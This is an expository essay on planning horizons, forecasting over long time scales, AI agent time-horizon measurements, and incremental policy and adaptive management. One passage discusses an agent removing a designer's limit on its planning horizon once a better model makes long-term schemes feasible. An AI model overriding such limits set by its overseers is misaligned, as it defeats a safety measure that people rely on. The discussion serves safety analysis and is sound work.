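An agent that plans over a short horizon only because its model is poor should plan further ahead as the model improves. In the bound by Jiang and colleagues, the term for model errors shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, so the planning discount factor that minimizes the bound rises to the true discount factor.

The bound also suggests how fast the horizon should grow. In the example with ten states and a true horizon of 100 steps, it came to 100 − H + (5.2/√n)H² for a planning horizon of H steps and n observations of each action in each state. This is smallest at

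$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{10.4}$$

A hundred times as much data makes the model's errors about ten times smaller and the best planning horizon about ten times longer, up to the task's true horizon.

Experience with similar problems can help too. *POMRL* gave an agent a series of 15 random environments that differed only slightly, with five observations of each action in each state. The agent combined each new set of observations with the average of its earlier models. The planning factor with the smallest loss rose from below 0.5 in the first environments to above 0.7 in the later ones, still well short of the true factor of 0.99. When the environments differed more, the best factor stayed at about 0.5, because the earlier data were less useful for predicting the next environment.

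One of the schedules in *POMRL* raises the planning factor automatically according to

$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{1}{T^{1/5}}$$

where T grows with the amount of relevant data. The effective horizon is then T^(1/5), so ten times the data lengthens it by only 58 percent. A second schedule uses the bound itself. Both lost less reward than planning at 0.99 throughout, and after enough environments they also beat the best fixed factor.

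More training data won't always make a longer planning horizon worthwhile. The model in Talvitie's Shooter game predicted each pixel separately, and no number of recorded games would have fixed that. Palenicek and colleagues found that rollouts of more than about five steps brought no further gain even with an exact model.

### What ten times less error buys

Suppose a plan fails if any one step goes wrong, and each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others. The chance that n steps all succeed is pⁿ, which falls to one half at

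$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

This 50 percent horizon is 69 steps if each step is 99 percent reliable, and 693 steps if each is 99.9 percent reliable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that accuracy gains that look negligible on short tasks can make much longer tasks possible.

Making the model more accurate helps far less when each step also magnifies the errors from earlier steps. The table shows how many steps it takes for a prediction to be a metre off when each step adds at most a millimetre of new error, and when each adds at most a tenth of a millimetre.

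| How earlier errors develop | 1 mm of new error per step | 0.1 mm of new error per step |
|---|---|---|
| They stay the same size | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
| They grow by 5 percent per step | 81 steps | 127 steps |
| They double at each step | 10 steps | 13 steps |

If errors double at each step, making a model ten times more accurate lengthens its usable planning horizon by about 3.3 steps (the base-2 logarithm of 10), however accurate it was before. Extending the horizon from 10 steps to 100 would require one-step errors about 10²⁷ times smaller.

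The formula for independent steps assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake, which makes it too pessimistic for many tasks. It also assumes that a mistake doesn't make the next one more likely.

### Agents misled by their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested that last assumption on large language models. They gave each model a list that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and the models had to answer without reasoning first.

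Accuracy fell as the task went on. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them had made a mistake in more than half of its runs, which implies an average accuracy of at most about 95 percent per turn.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a record in which they controlled the share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even when the record had no errors, so its length was part of the problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely avoided this decline. But the models, including the largest, did worse when the record contained more errors. Language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a record full of mistakes, that may be with another mistake.

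The problem resembles the one in Shooter, where a garbled screen led the model to draw a worse one. It also seems fixable. Versions of the Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because the training rewards success instead of likely text, or because the models worked out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers. For models that don't reason first, removing the earlier turns helped, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

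Reasoning also greatly increased how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. Large models that answered without reasoning first could add no more than six. Two 2025 models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 2,176 and 432. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have got 99.99 percent of steps right. But a sum can be split into parts, so it may not test long chains of dependent steps. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

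### How long a task AI agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress on more realistic work. Its 50 percent time horizon is the length of task that METR expects an AI agent to complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task counts as long only if it can't easily be split into shorter ones, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks.

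*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) shows the horizon growing very quickly, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) to 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last figure is very uncertain (confidence interval 5 to 66 hours) because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (Marcus) puts at about 16 hours. METR warned then that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

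METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. For example, METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

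Multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. The systems found tasks that take people 30 minutes almost as easy as tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks therefore added much less difficulty than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

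A 50 percent success rate is also a low standard, as Marcus stresses, and the horizon at higher standards depends heavily on how success declines as tasks get longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. This is the formula for independent steps, with minutes in place of steps. If an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks, it should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

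Ord withdrew this idea in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had used a more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution. With T as the 50 percent horizon, it gives the chance of completing a task of length t as

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T)^k}$$

k is 1 when the failure rate is constant and below 1 when the rate declines over the task. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every AI system, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. The table shows the effect of a lower k.

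| Length of task | Constant failure rate | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the 50% horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

The AI agents therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on short ones than a constant rate would imply. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, a constant rate would give a 99 percent horizon of about 10 minutes, while the Weibull formula with k = 0.6 gives 37 seconds. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull formula, and Ord notes that it can give a 99 percent horizon 20 times as long. He concludes that horizons at this level of reliability are "deeply uncertain".

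The failure rate can decline even if agents don't become more careful as they work. Sozou's argument about unknown hazards offers one explanation. If some tasks suit an agent and others don't, the failures come early, and the tasks it hasn't yet failed are mostly the suitable ones. METR's data show this kind of mixture. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

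Horizons are shorter on actual work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on internal research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. These estimates imply a 50 percent horizon of two or three hours, compared with 12 hours or more for the best models on METR's tasks. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses similar company data to argue that horizons on real work are growing much more slowly than benchmark trends predict.

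### Completing a task is not foreseeing its consequences

A time horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean that an agent can predict what will happen 16 hours from now. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. An agent can do this by making a change, reading the error message and deciding what to try next, so it may never need to predict more than a few steps ahead.

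A quick task can require a lot of foresight. Signing a ten-year lease takes a minute, but deciding whether to sign it requires thinking ten years ahead. METR's time-horizon measure counts the working time a task needs, not the time until its effects appear, and a test that ends when the work is finished can't detect harm that occurs a year later.

The tasks also leave out much of what makes long-run consequences hard to predict. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences from real work. A computer can score every task automatically, and none involves other agents. Few carry severe penalties for mistakes, and an agent doesn't need to foresee mistakes it can undo.

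Progress on these tasks may not carry over to foresight, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check success immediately. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction. Long-run consequences are slow to confirm by definition. An agent can practise fixing a program thousands of times in a day, but it can't observe the ten-year results of thousands of leases.

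A more direct test would vary how many steps ahead an agent simulates and compare its choices, as Hamrick and colleagues did with MuZero. Measuring the length of the tasks an agent completes can't replace this test.

### Reasons that may remain

Some reasons for a short horizon remain even if the model improves greatly. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially until the prediction is no better than a guess, so more accurate measurement and modelling add only a few more useful steps, as the last row of the table on doubling errors shows. But chaos limits detailed predictions more than general ones. A homeowner can be confident that a year of weather will damage bare wood without knowing whether it will rain on a given afternoon next spring. Chaos is therefore a reason for an agent to avoid long, detailed rollouts, but not to ignore late consequences that it can predict in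 outline.

Other people and agents may change their behavior in response to a plan. Suppose a petrol station has often cut its prices for a single day and sold 30 percent more fuel, while its rival did nothing. A model trained on records of these cuts may correctly predict sales on the first day of a permanent cut, but its forecast for the year will be wrong if the rival matches the cut within a week. More records of one-day cuts won't correct this error. A station that plans one day at a time avoids relying on the yearly forecast, but it may start a price war that it can't end.

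*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points out that the most important events, such as rare faults and safety-critical failures, may never appear in a fixed training set, and that physical systems keep changing after the data are collected. Even a long record without disasters doesn't prove that an action is safe. If an action causes a disaster 0.3 percent of the time, there is a 5 percent chance that 1,000 tries will include no disasters. An agent that then takes the action 693 times has an 88 percent chance of causing at least one.

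A shorter planning horizon would not reduce that risk if the agent still acted 693 times. Penalizing unfamiliar actions, or limiting how often the agent may take them, addresses the problem more directly.

Errors that the agent can't detect are especially troublesome because they affect its choice of horizon. One-step tests could not distinguish Talvitie's two Shooter models, and comparing networks' predictions won't reveal a mistake they share. An agent could therefore lengthen its plans where its model appears to have improved but is still wrong. To justify a 50-step plan, it would need to check predictions 50 steps ahead, under the kinds of actions it intends to take.

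### A short horizon that the agent has reason to extend

If an agent cares about the long run but plans over a short horizon because its model has errors, it has a reason to plan further ahead when those errors shrink. In the choice between Safe and Wait, planning with a discount factor of 0.7 could be sensible after three tries of Wait. After 100 tries, it prevents almost no mistakes, but the agent still loses 0.44, measured by its own goal, if Wait yields its reward 80 percent of the time.

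An agent's planning horizon can grow as its model improves, even if the agent doesn't understand why. The schedules in *POMRL* raise the planning discount factor as data accumulate. Cross-validation, which Jiang and colleagues used to choose the factor, tends to select higher values when there are more data. In the method by Ni and colleagues, a rollout continues until the networks' predictions differ too much, so a model that covers more situations would tend to produce longer rollouts with the same settings. An agent that writes its own plans in words could also decide to think further ahead.

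A designer may argue that an agent is safe because it can't plan far enough ahead to carry out a harmful long-term scheme. If only a poor model keeps its plans short, that argument gets weaker as the agent becomes more capable, which is when the designer needs it most. The argument may fail even earlier if the agent bootstraps from a good estimate of later value, because it can then pursue long-term goals with short rollouts.

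A limit on the planning horizon lasts longer if it doesn't depend on the quality of the model. If later rewards might be cancelled, an agent still has reason to discount them when its model improves. A better model also gives a myopic agent no reason to look further ahead. A designer can instead fix the planning horizon of an agent that values the long run. But as the model improves, that agent gives up more of what it values by planning over a short horizon, so the limit must hold even if the agent has a reason to remove it and the ability to do so.

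## Forecasting records and field experiments on distant consequences

Some distant consequences are easier to predict than the steps that lead to them. If someone pours a litre of water at 80°C into three litres at 20°C, nobody can predict how the water will swirl, but we can calculate from conservation of energy that the mixture will end up at 35°C. An agent that ignores everything after the first few swirls, because it can't predict the later ones, also gives up a reliable forecast of the final temperature.

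### Predictable results of unpredictable steps

Averages are often predictable in this way. Suppose the chance of a dry day is 80 percent after a dry day and 40 percent after a wet day. Knowing today's weather barely helps a homeowner predict the weather a week from now. But she can expect about 243 dry days in a year, and the number will be between 216 and 270 in about 95 percent of years.

Stocks that accumulate, such as water in a tank, can be even more predictable. Suppose a household has 100,000 litres of rainwater and uses an average of 100 litres a day more than the rain replaces. The daily change varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 500 litres. After n days the expected fall is 100n litres, but its standard deviation is only 500√n litres, because wet and dry days partly cancel out.

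| Days ahead | Expected fall | Standard deviation | Chance that the level is lower than today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 litres | 500 litres | 58% |
| 25 | 2,500 litres | 2,500 litres | 84% |
| 100 | 10,000 litres | 5,000 litres | 98% |
| 400 | 40,000 litres | 10,000 litres | more than 99.99% |

The direction of the change becomes easier to predict with distance. Forecasting from the average daily change needs no rollout, so errors don't compound from step to step, but the average has to be right. If the forecast assumes that the household uses 100 litres a day more than the rain replaces, and the true figure is 50, the forecast for day 400 is 20,000 litres too low, and the error is larger for later days.

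A household that plans 30 days ahead would first foresee the tank running out when about 3,000 litres were left, perhaps too late to drill a well.

Populations are stocks too, since most of the people who will be alive next year are already alive. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving lists a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The actual number was about 6.1 billion.

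A predictable outcome matters to a decision only if the decision affects it. A cup of coffee will be at room temperature by tonight whether or not anyone stirs it, so a planner loses nothing by ignoring its final temperature. But a litre of water left in a tank today will still be there months later, unless the tank overflows.

### Weather and climate

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that tiny errors in measurements of the atmosphere grow so quickly that detailed weather forecasts lose their value after about two weeks. According to *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024), conventional weather models do lose accuracy after about that long, although the limit depends on the weather pattern, the variable and the measure of accuracy.

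AI doesn't offer an easy way around this limit, even if a designer trains a model to jump straight to the weather a month ahead, like the multi-step prediction models described earlier. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* explains that chaos soon destroys the link between a slightly inaccurate starting state and the later weather, so the model has almost nothing to learn from.

Weather may be predictable further ahead than Lorenz thought. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) used an AI weather model, GraphCast, to find small adjustments to the starting state that made its predictions of past weather more accurate. With these adjustments, the predictions remained useful for at least 33 days. A forecaster can't make the same adjustments in advance, because finding them requires knowing the weather that followed. The adjusted states also improved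 Pangu-Weather's predictions, but by less, so part of the gain probably came from correcting GraphCast's own biases.

Climate scientists have predicted average temperatures much further ahead. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared old projections of the global average temperature with the temperatures observed after they were published. It covered 14 projections from papers published between 1970 and 1993 that gave both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide levels, plus one from each of the first three reports of the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science. The comparisons ran until 2017 or the end of the projection.

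Of the 17 projections, 10 were consistent with the observed warming, meaning the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little. Their average skill score was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming no warming, so their typical error was about 31 percent of the error from assuming no warming.

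A climate projection can fail because the modellers misunderstand the climate or because they guess future emissions wrongly. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues also calculated how much each model warmed in response to a given forcing. Forcing is a change in the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it emits, in watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts, so the implied warming from a doubling is

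$$3.7 \times \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

where ΔT is the change in temperature and ΔF the change in forcing caused by people. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The table shows the skill scores of four of them.

| Projection | Skill on warming over time | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell (1970) | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider (1971) | 0.19 | 0.42 |
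| Hansen and colleagues (1988), middle scenario | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Manabe and Stouffer (1993) | 0.71 | 0.87 |

Hansen's middle scenario overestimated warming by about 54 percent, largely because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. The climate model was much more accurate than the emissions assumptions. The model's response to forcing is the more important test for a government choosing between emission policies, because the government needs to know what each policy would lead to.

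RealClimate (2019), a website where climate scientists explain their work, cites the results as evidence that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons". But some of the earliest projections were right partly by luck. Several from the 1970s, including Mitchell's, assumed that the atmosphere adjusts instantly to forcing, which exaggerates warming because the oceans take time to heat up. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which understates warming, so the two errors largely cancelled out.

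Noisy temperatures also make consistency an easy test to pass. The 95 percent interval for the skill of the IPCC's 2001 projection is 0.15 to 0.98. Hausfather and colleagues left the panel's 2007 projection out of their main analysis because ten years was too short to draw many useful conclusions, although it is far longer than any weather forecast can cover.

A planner that ignored everything beyond two weeks because weather forecasts fail that far ahead would discard a useful forecast of the effect of emissions. It could safely discard a prediction of rain on a particular day in 2050. The record covers only the global average, so it doesn't show that a town could rely on a similar projection of its own rainfall.

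### Expert forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Some political variables change slowly. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts that experts and educated non-experts made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that borders would change, through secession or otherwise.

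The Brier score used to grade the forecasts is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent gives a score of 0.25. The comparison forecast in the table gives every country the true frequency of change at that distance, which nobody could have known in advance.

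| Topic and distance | True base rate as forecast | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In 25-year forecasts, the nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72 percent to the countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9 percent to the others. Non-experts gave 52 and 13 percent. In five-year forecasts, the experts only matched the base rate. In forecasts about borders, both groups beat the base rate, but expertise made no difference, and errors grew with the time horizon about 2.5 times as fast as in the nuclear forecasts.

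The nuclear experts' 25-year forecasts were about as accurate as anyone's five-year forecasts about borders, and the two kinds of events were about equally common. Discounting forecasts by distance in time alone would give the 25-year forecasts far less weight, which is the mistake Parfit objected to.

Forecasting whether something will happen within 25 years is easier than forecasting when, but the forecaster still has to judge how risk adds up. A constant 10 percent risk per five years comes to 41 percent over 25 years. Forecasters gave higher estimates for longer periods, but when their shortest-range estimate was 10 percent or more, the increase was usually smaller than a constant risk implies. A planner who extends short-range estimates by intuition may make the same mistake and underestimate later risks.

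This evidence is thin, as Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge. The 1988 group had 13 people, including four nuclear experts, and the 1997 group had 34, including 11 nuclear experts. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared nuclear weapons during the whole period, so the experts' advantage depends heavily on three countries. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, suggests that the results may reflect a mix of easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters.

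The experts also scored better because no nuclear war occurred. In 1997 they put the probability of one within ten years at 5 percent on average, compared with 13 percent for non-experts. If a war had broken out by 2007, the experts' Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73. Forecasters can therefore have excellent records while underestimating the risk of a rare disaster, as long as it does not happen.

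### AI forecasters and lead time

AI systems now compete with good human forecasters, mostly on questions about the next few months. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people chosen for their outstanding records. But the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute compared performance on different questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reported a direct contest in which ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the ten best AI systems, though the margin was not statistically significant.

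*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) measured how forecast accuracy changed with the time left before a question was settled. Both AI models and prediction markets generally became more accurate as the date approached and new information came out. Some models beat the market at longer lead times, but markets reacted faster to late news and were the most accurate near the end. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison may have changed.

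None of this shows how well AI systems can forecast years ahead. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, written before the July results, points out that most questions settled by then were short-range. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison. But the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) makes a similar point about the Metaculus Cup, a four-month contest that an AI system won for the first time in September 2026. Competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested them rigorously over years.

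How far ahead people can forecast reliably also depends on the forecaster. The same article cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. A fixed 60-day cut-off would discard most of what the better forecasters know.

But forecasting contests mostly test predictions of what will happen, while a planner has to know how much its own choice would change the outcome. Experiments can measure that effect directly.

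### Google's experiments with advertisements

A website that shows more advertisements usually earns more at first. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, studied what happens after Google's users change their behavior in response. They distinguished the short-term effect, which appears during an ordinary experiment, from the effect after a full launch.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), a companion article, describes the main long-term effects as ads blindness, in which users become less inclined to interact with advertisements, and ads sightedness, in which they become more inclined to. *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the research, explains that a site has to use worse advertisements to show more of them, and that users then look at advertisements less, click on them less and return to the site less often.

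An experiment can separate this learning from the immediate effect. For some months, one group sees more advertisements while another sees the usual number, and then both see the same advertisements. If the first group now clicks less, the difference must come from what its members learned.

Suppose that extra advertisements raise revenue by 5 percent at once but gradually make users 8 percent less likely to click, with 1/60 of the remaining decline happening each day. After two weeks, revenue is still 3.3 percent higher, so a short test would be misleading. Revenue falls below its original level after about 54 days and ends up 3.4 percent lower. But total revenue since the change stays higher than it would have been without the extra advertisements for about 132 days, so even a firm that planned four months ahead would choose them.

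*Focus on the Long-term* reports that in the long experiments, showing fewer advertisements earned less at first but more in the long run, and that Google then cut advertising on mobile devices by half. The evidence is one company's account of its own business, but it is a clear case of a short horizon getting the sign of an effect wrong, not just its size.

The firm needed to predict only the average change in habits across millions of users, not any one user's next click. That change builds up over time, much as the drop in the water tank's level does.

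### Short-term measures of long-term effects

Long-term results can take years to appear, so researchers often look for an early substitute, or surrogate. Doctors may use tumour size as a surrogate for survival. A World Bank blog post gives the example of education programmes, which researchers tend to judge by test scores although they want to know whether the children later find better jobs.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one prediction. Researchers first use people whose full history they know to estimate the average long-term outcome Y for each set of early outcomes s:

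$$h(s)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S=s]$$

They then run the new experiment for a short time, calculate h for everyone in it, and compare the averages:

$$\text{estimated effect}=\mathbb{E}[h(S)\mid\text{treated}]-\mathbb{E}[h(S)\mid\text{untreated}]$$

Suppose people who have a job after 18 months go on to work 60 percent of the following years, and people without one work 30 percent. If a training course raises the share with a job after 18 months from 50 to 60 percent, its estimated long-term effect is to raise the share of later years worked by 3 percentage points, a tenth of the 30-point difference between the two groups.

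Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California with nine years of results. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the effect on average employment over the nine years, with a standard error 35 percent smaller than that of an estimate from the full record. The six-quarter estimate can be more precise because it leaves out later changes in employment unrelated to the training. But the researchers knew that six quarters were enough only because they could check against all nine years.

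The method requires that the early measures capture everything about the treatment that matters later. *The Surrogate Index* calls this the Prentice surrogacy assumption. It fails if the course in the example places people in temporary jobs that don't lead to further work, and the true effect could then be zero. Conversely, a longer course may keep people out of work for the first 18 months and so look harmful, even if the skills help them for decades. The estimate will also be wrong if the link between early and late outcomes has changed since the earlier data were collected, for example because of a recession.

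A surrogate index serves the same purpose as the value estimate at the end of a truncated rollout. The early outcomes correspond to the state at the cut-off, and the surrogacy assumption requires this state to contain everything about earlier actions that affects later rewards. In the advertising decision, a short-horizon agent would choose more advertisements if its index contained only current revenue. If the index also included how willing users are to click, the agent could detect the harm early.

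Using an index to choose among many actions is riskier than using it to evaluate one, because the search tends to pick actions whose value the index overestimates, as it does with a learned model. Athey and colleagues work out the bias that results when their assumptions fail, and suggest using other outcomes to check those assumptions. In the training example, researchers could check a prediction of employment in year three before relying on the one for year nine.

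### Forecasts that someone chose to record

Researchers can only score long-range forecasts that someone wrote down clearly, so the successful ones don't show that distant consequences in general are predictable. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) found that old long-range forecasts were often too vague to judge, or concerned things nobody had reliably measured since. The forecasts that can be scored tend to be about quantities with good statistics, such as population and temperature, many of which change slowly.

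Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving variables to give the forecasters "a sporting chance", and they left out countries such as Iceland, which would have made the task too easy. Choosing only questions that divide informed people would bias the record the other way by leaving out reliable but dull forecasts, such as that bare wood will rot. As a partial remedy, they suggest that people who disagree about long-range forecasting take turns choosing the questions.

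Forecasting records don't help with consequences that nobody has thought of. A company could record careful forecasts of next month's revenue for years without asking whether its users were learning to ignore its advertisements. A long experiment can reveal such an effect because it measures revenue itself, whatever causes the change. But it can't reveal harm to something the company doesn't measure, and the users in the experiment bear any harm that occurs before it ends.

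## Case histories of incremental policy and adaptive management

Governments can rarely test a policy the way Google tested its advertisements, by comparing a group that receives the change with one that doesn't. Political scientists have argued that governments should therefore change policy in small steps, and ecologists have argued that they should treat some of those steps as experiments. Both approaches keep each commitment short so that an agency can revise its policy before errors accumulate, but neither requires the agency to care less about the long run.

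### The case for small steps

*The Science of 'Muddling Through'* (Lindblom, 1959) describes two ways an administrator might make policy on inflation. In the first, he ranks every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings. He then lists every possible policy, including abolishing all markets, and uses theory to work out which one serves those values best.

In the second approach, the policymaker picks a simple goal, such as steady prices, and compares a few policies familiar from past disputes. He predicts their effects mainly from experience with similar small steps. Because he expects only partial success, he expects to repeat the process endlessly.

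Lindblom thought that nobody has the knowledge or the time to use the first method on a complex problem. The second requires much less. To choose between a fuel tax of 50 cents and one of 52 cents, the administrator needs to know only how their effects differ. If he is wrong, the error is small, he can often correct it quickly, and he learns something about the next step.

The philosopher Karl Popper had made a similar argument for what he called piecemeal social engineering in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). A reformer who changes one institution at a time can compare the result with what he expected. If he redesigns a whole society at once, so many things change together that nobody can tell which change caused which result.

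Lindblom's incremental method is much like re-planning at every step with a model that is accurate only near the present situation. It also shares the weakness of ignoring many possible important consequences, as Lindblom's administrator would readily admit. Lindblom relied on other agencies and interest groups to object when a policy harmed them, but people who aren't born yet have no interest group, and nobody objects to an unforeseen harm.

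According to *Incrementalism* (Bendor, 2015), Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning has held up well. The paper reports that his alternative has almost disappeared as a complete strategy, but that its separate elements are thriving in many fields, often in combination with optimization.

### Inertia, direction and hidden harm

Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that small steps work only if present policy is broadly satisfactory and the problem and the available remedies are not changing much. Otherwise there is no record of similar steps to learn from. He feared that Lindblom's argument would give officials an excuse for inertia.

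Lindblom replied in 1979, in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through*, that many small changes in quick succession can transform a policy faster than an occasional large one. Cutting a pollutant by 7 percent a year, for example, halves it within ten years. This answers the worry about speed, but it doesn't help an agency facing a new problem with no relevant experience.

Amitai Etzioni argued in 1967 that small steps without an overall direction may cancel out or lead in a circle. He proposed mixed scanning, which he compared to a weather satellite with two cameras. One views the whole sky in little detail, and the other examines the places where the first detects something unusual. An agency would review its general direction from time to time and take small steps in between, though the broad review may miss a danger that looks minor from a distance. In 1979 Lindblom himself recommended supplementing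 small-step analysis with broad and even utopian thinking.

Robert Goodin objects in *Political Theory and Public Policy* (1982) that the results of a policy's first steps can be misleading, because some effects appear only after a delay or once the policy crosses a threshold. This objection is more serious for an agency that relies on feedback.

Suppose a district permits one new well each year, and each well damages a nearby wetland eight years later. By the time officials see the first damage, they have permitted eight more wells whose effects are still to come. They could avoid this by waiting eight years between wells, but only if they already knew about the delay.

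A small trial can also make a good policy look bad if the benefits appear only above a threshold. Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, warned of this at Libby Dam in Montana. Sturgeon below the dam may need large spring floods to spawn, while the local trout do well in steady, cold water. A modest flood could harm the trout without being large enough to help the sturgeon, so officials who tried one would see only harm, even though a larger flood might save the sturgeon.

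### Policies as experiments

Adaptive management tries to make learning more systematic. C.S. Holling and colleagues set out the approach in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), and Walters developed its mathematics in a 1986 book. An agency agrees on its goals, lists several possible actions and writes down one or more models to predict each action's effects. It then acts, monitors the result, revises its models and chooses again.

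Writing down competing models is a safeguard against certainty-equivalence planning. As Parma, in *What Can Adaptive Management Do for Our Fish, Forests, Food, and Biodiversity?*, points out, managers tend to underestimate uncertainty and trust their forecasts too much. If an agency gives model i a probability of w_i, it can revise that probability after each observation with Bayes' rule:

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,L_i}{\sum_j w_j\,L_j}$$

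Here L_i is the probability that model i gave to what the agency then observed.

In passive adaptive management, the agency chooses whatever action currently looks best and learns from the results as they come. In active adaptive management, it sometimes chooses an action partly because the result will be informative. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, prefer this definition to an older one, which calls the approach active whenever an agency tests several models at once. They also argue that passive learning can be the better choice, for instance when more knowledge would hardly improve the results.

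A deliberate experiment gives up benefits now for better decisions later, as the scans did in the simulated search for a target. Suppose an agency cuts a fishery's catch by $3 million a year for 20 years to find out whether a larger stock would be more productive. There is a 50 percent chance that it would be, in which case the fishery earns $4 million a year more than before, indefinitely. Otherwise, catches return to their old level. The table gives the experiment's expected present value at different annual discount rates.

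| Discount rate | Cost of the experiment | Expected later gain | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $54 million | $164 million | +$110 million |
| 2% | $49 million | $67 million | +$18 million |
| 3% | $45 million | $37 million | −$8 million |
| 5% | $37 million | $15 million | −$22 million |

The agency could call off the experiment before any season, so it never commits to more than a year at a time. But it has reason to begin only if it counts benefits that arrive decades later, because even with no discounting, the expected gains don't repay the cost until year 50.

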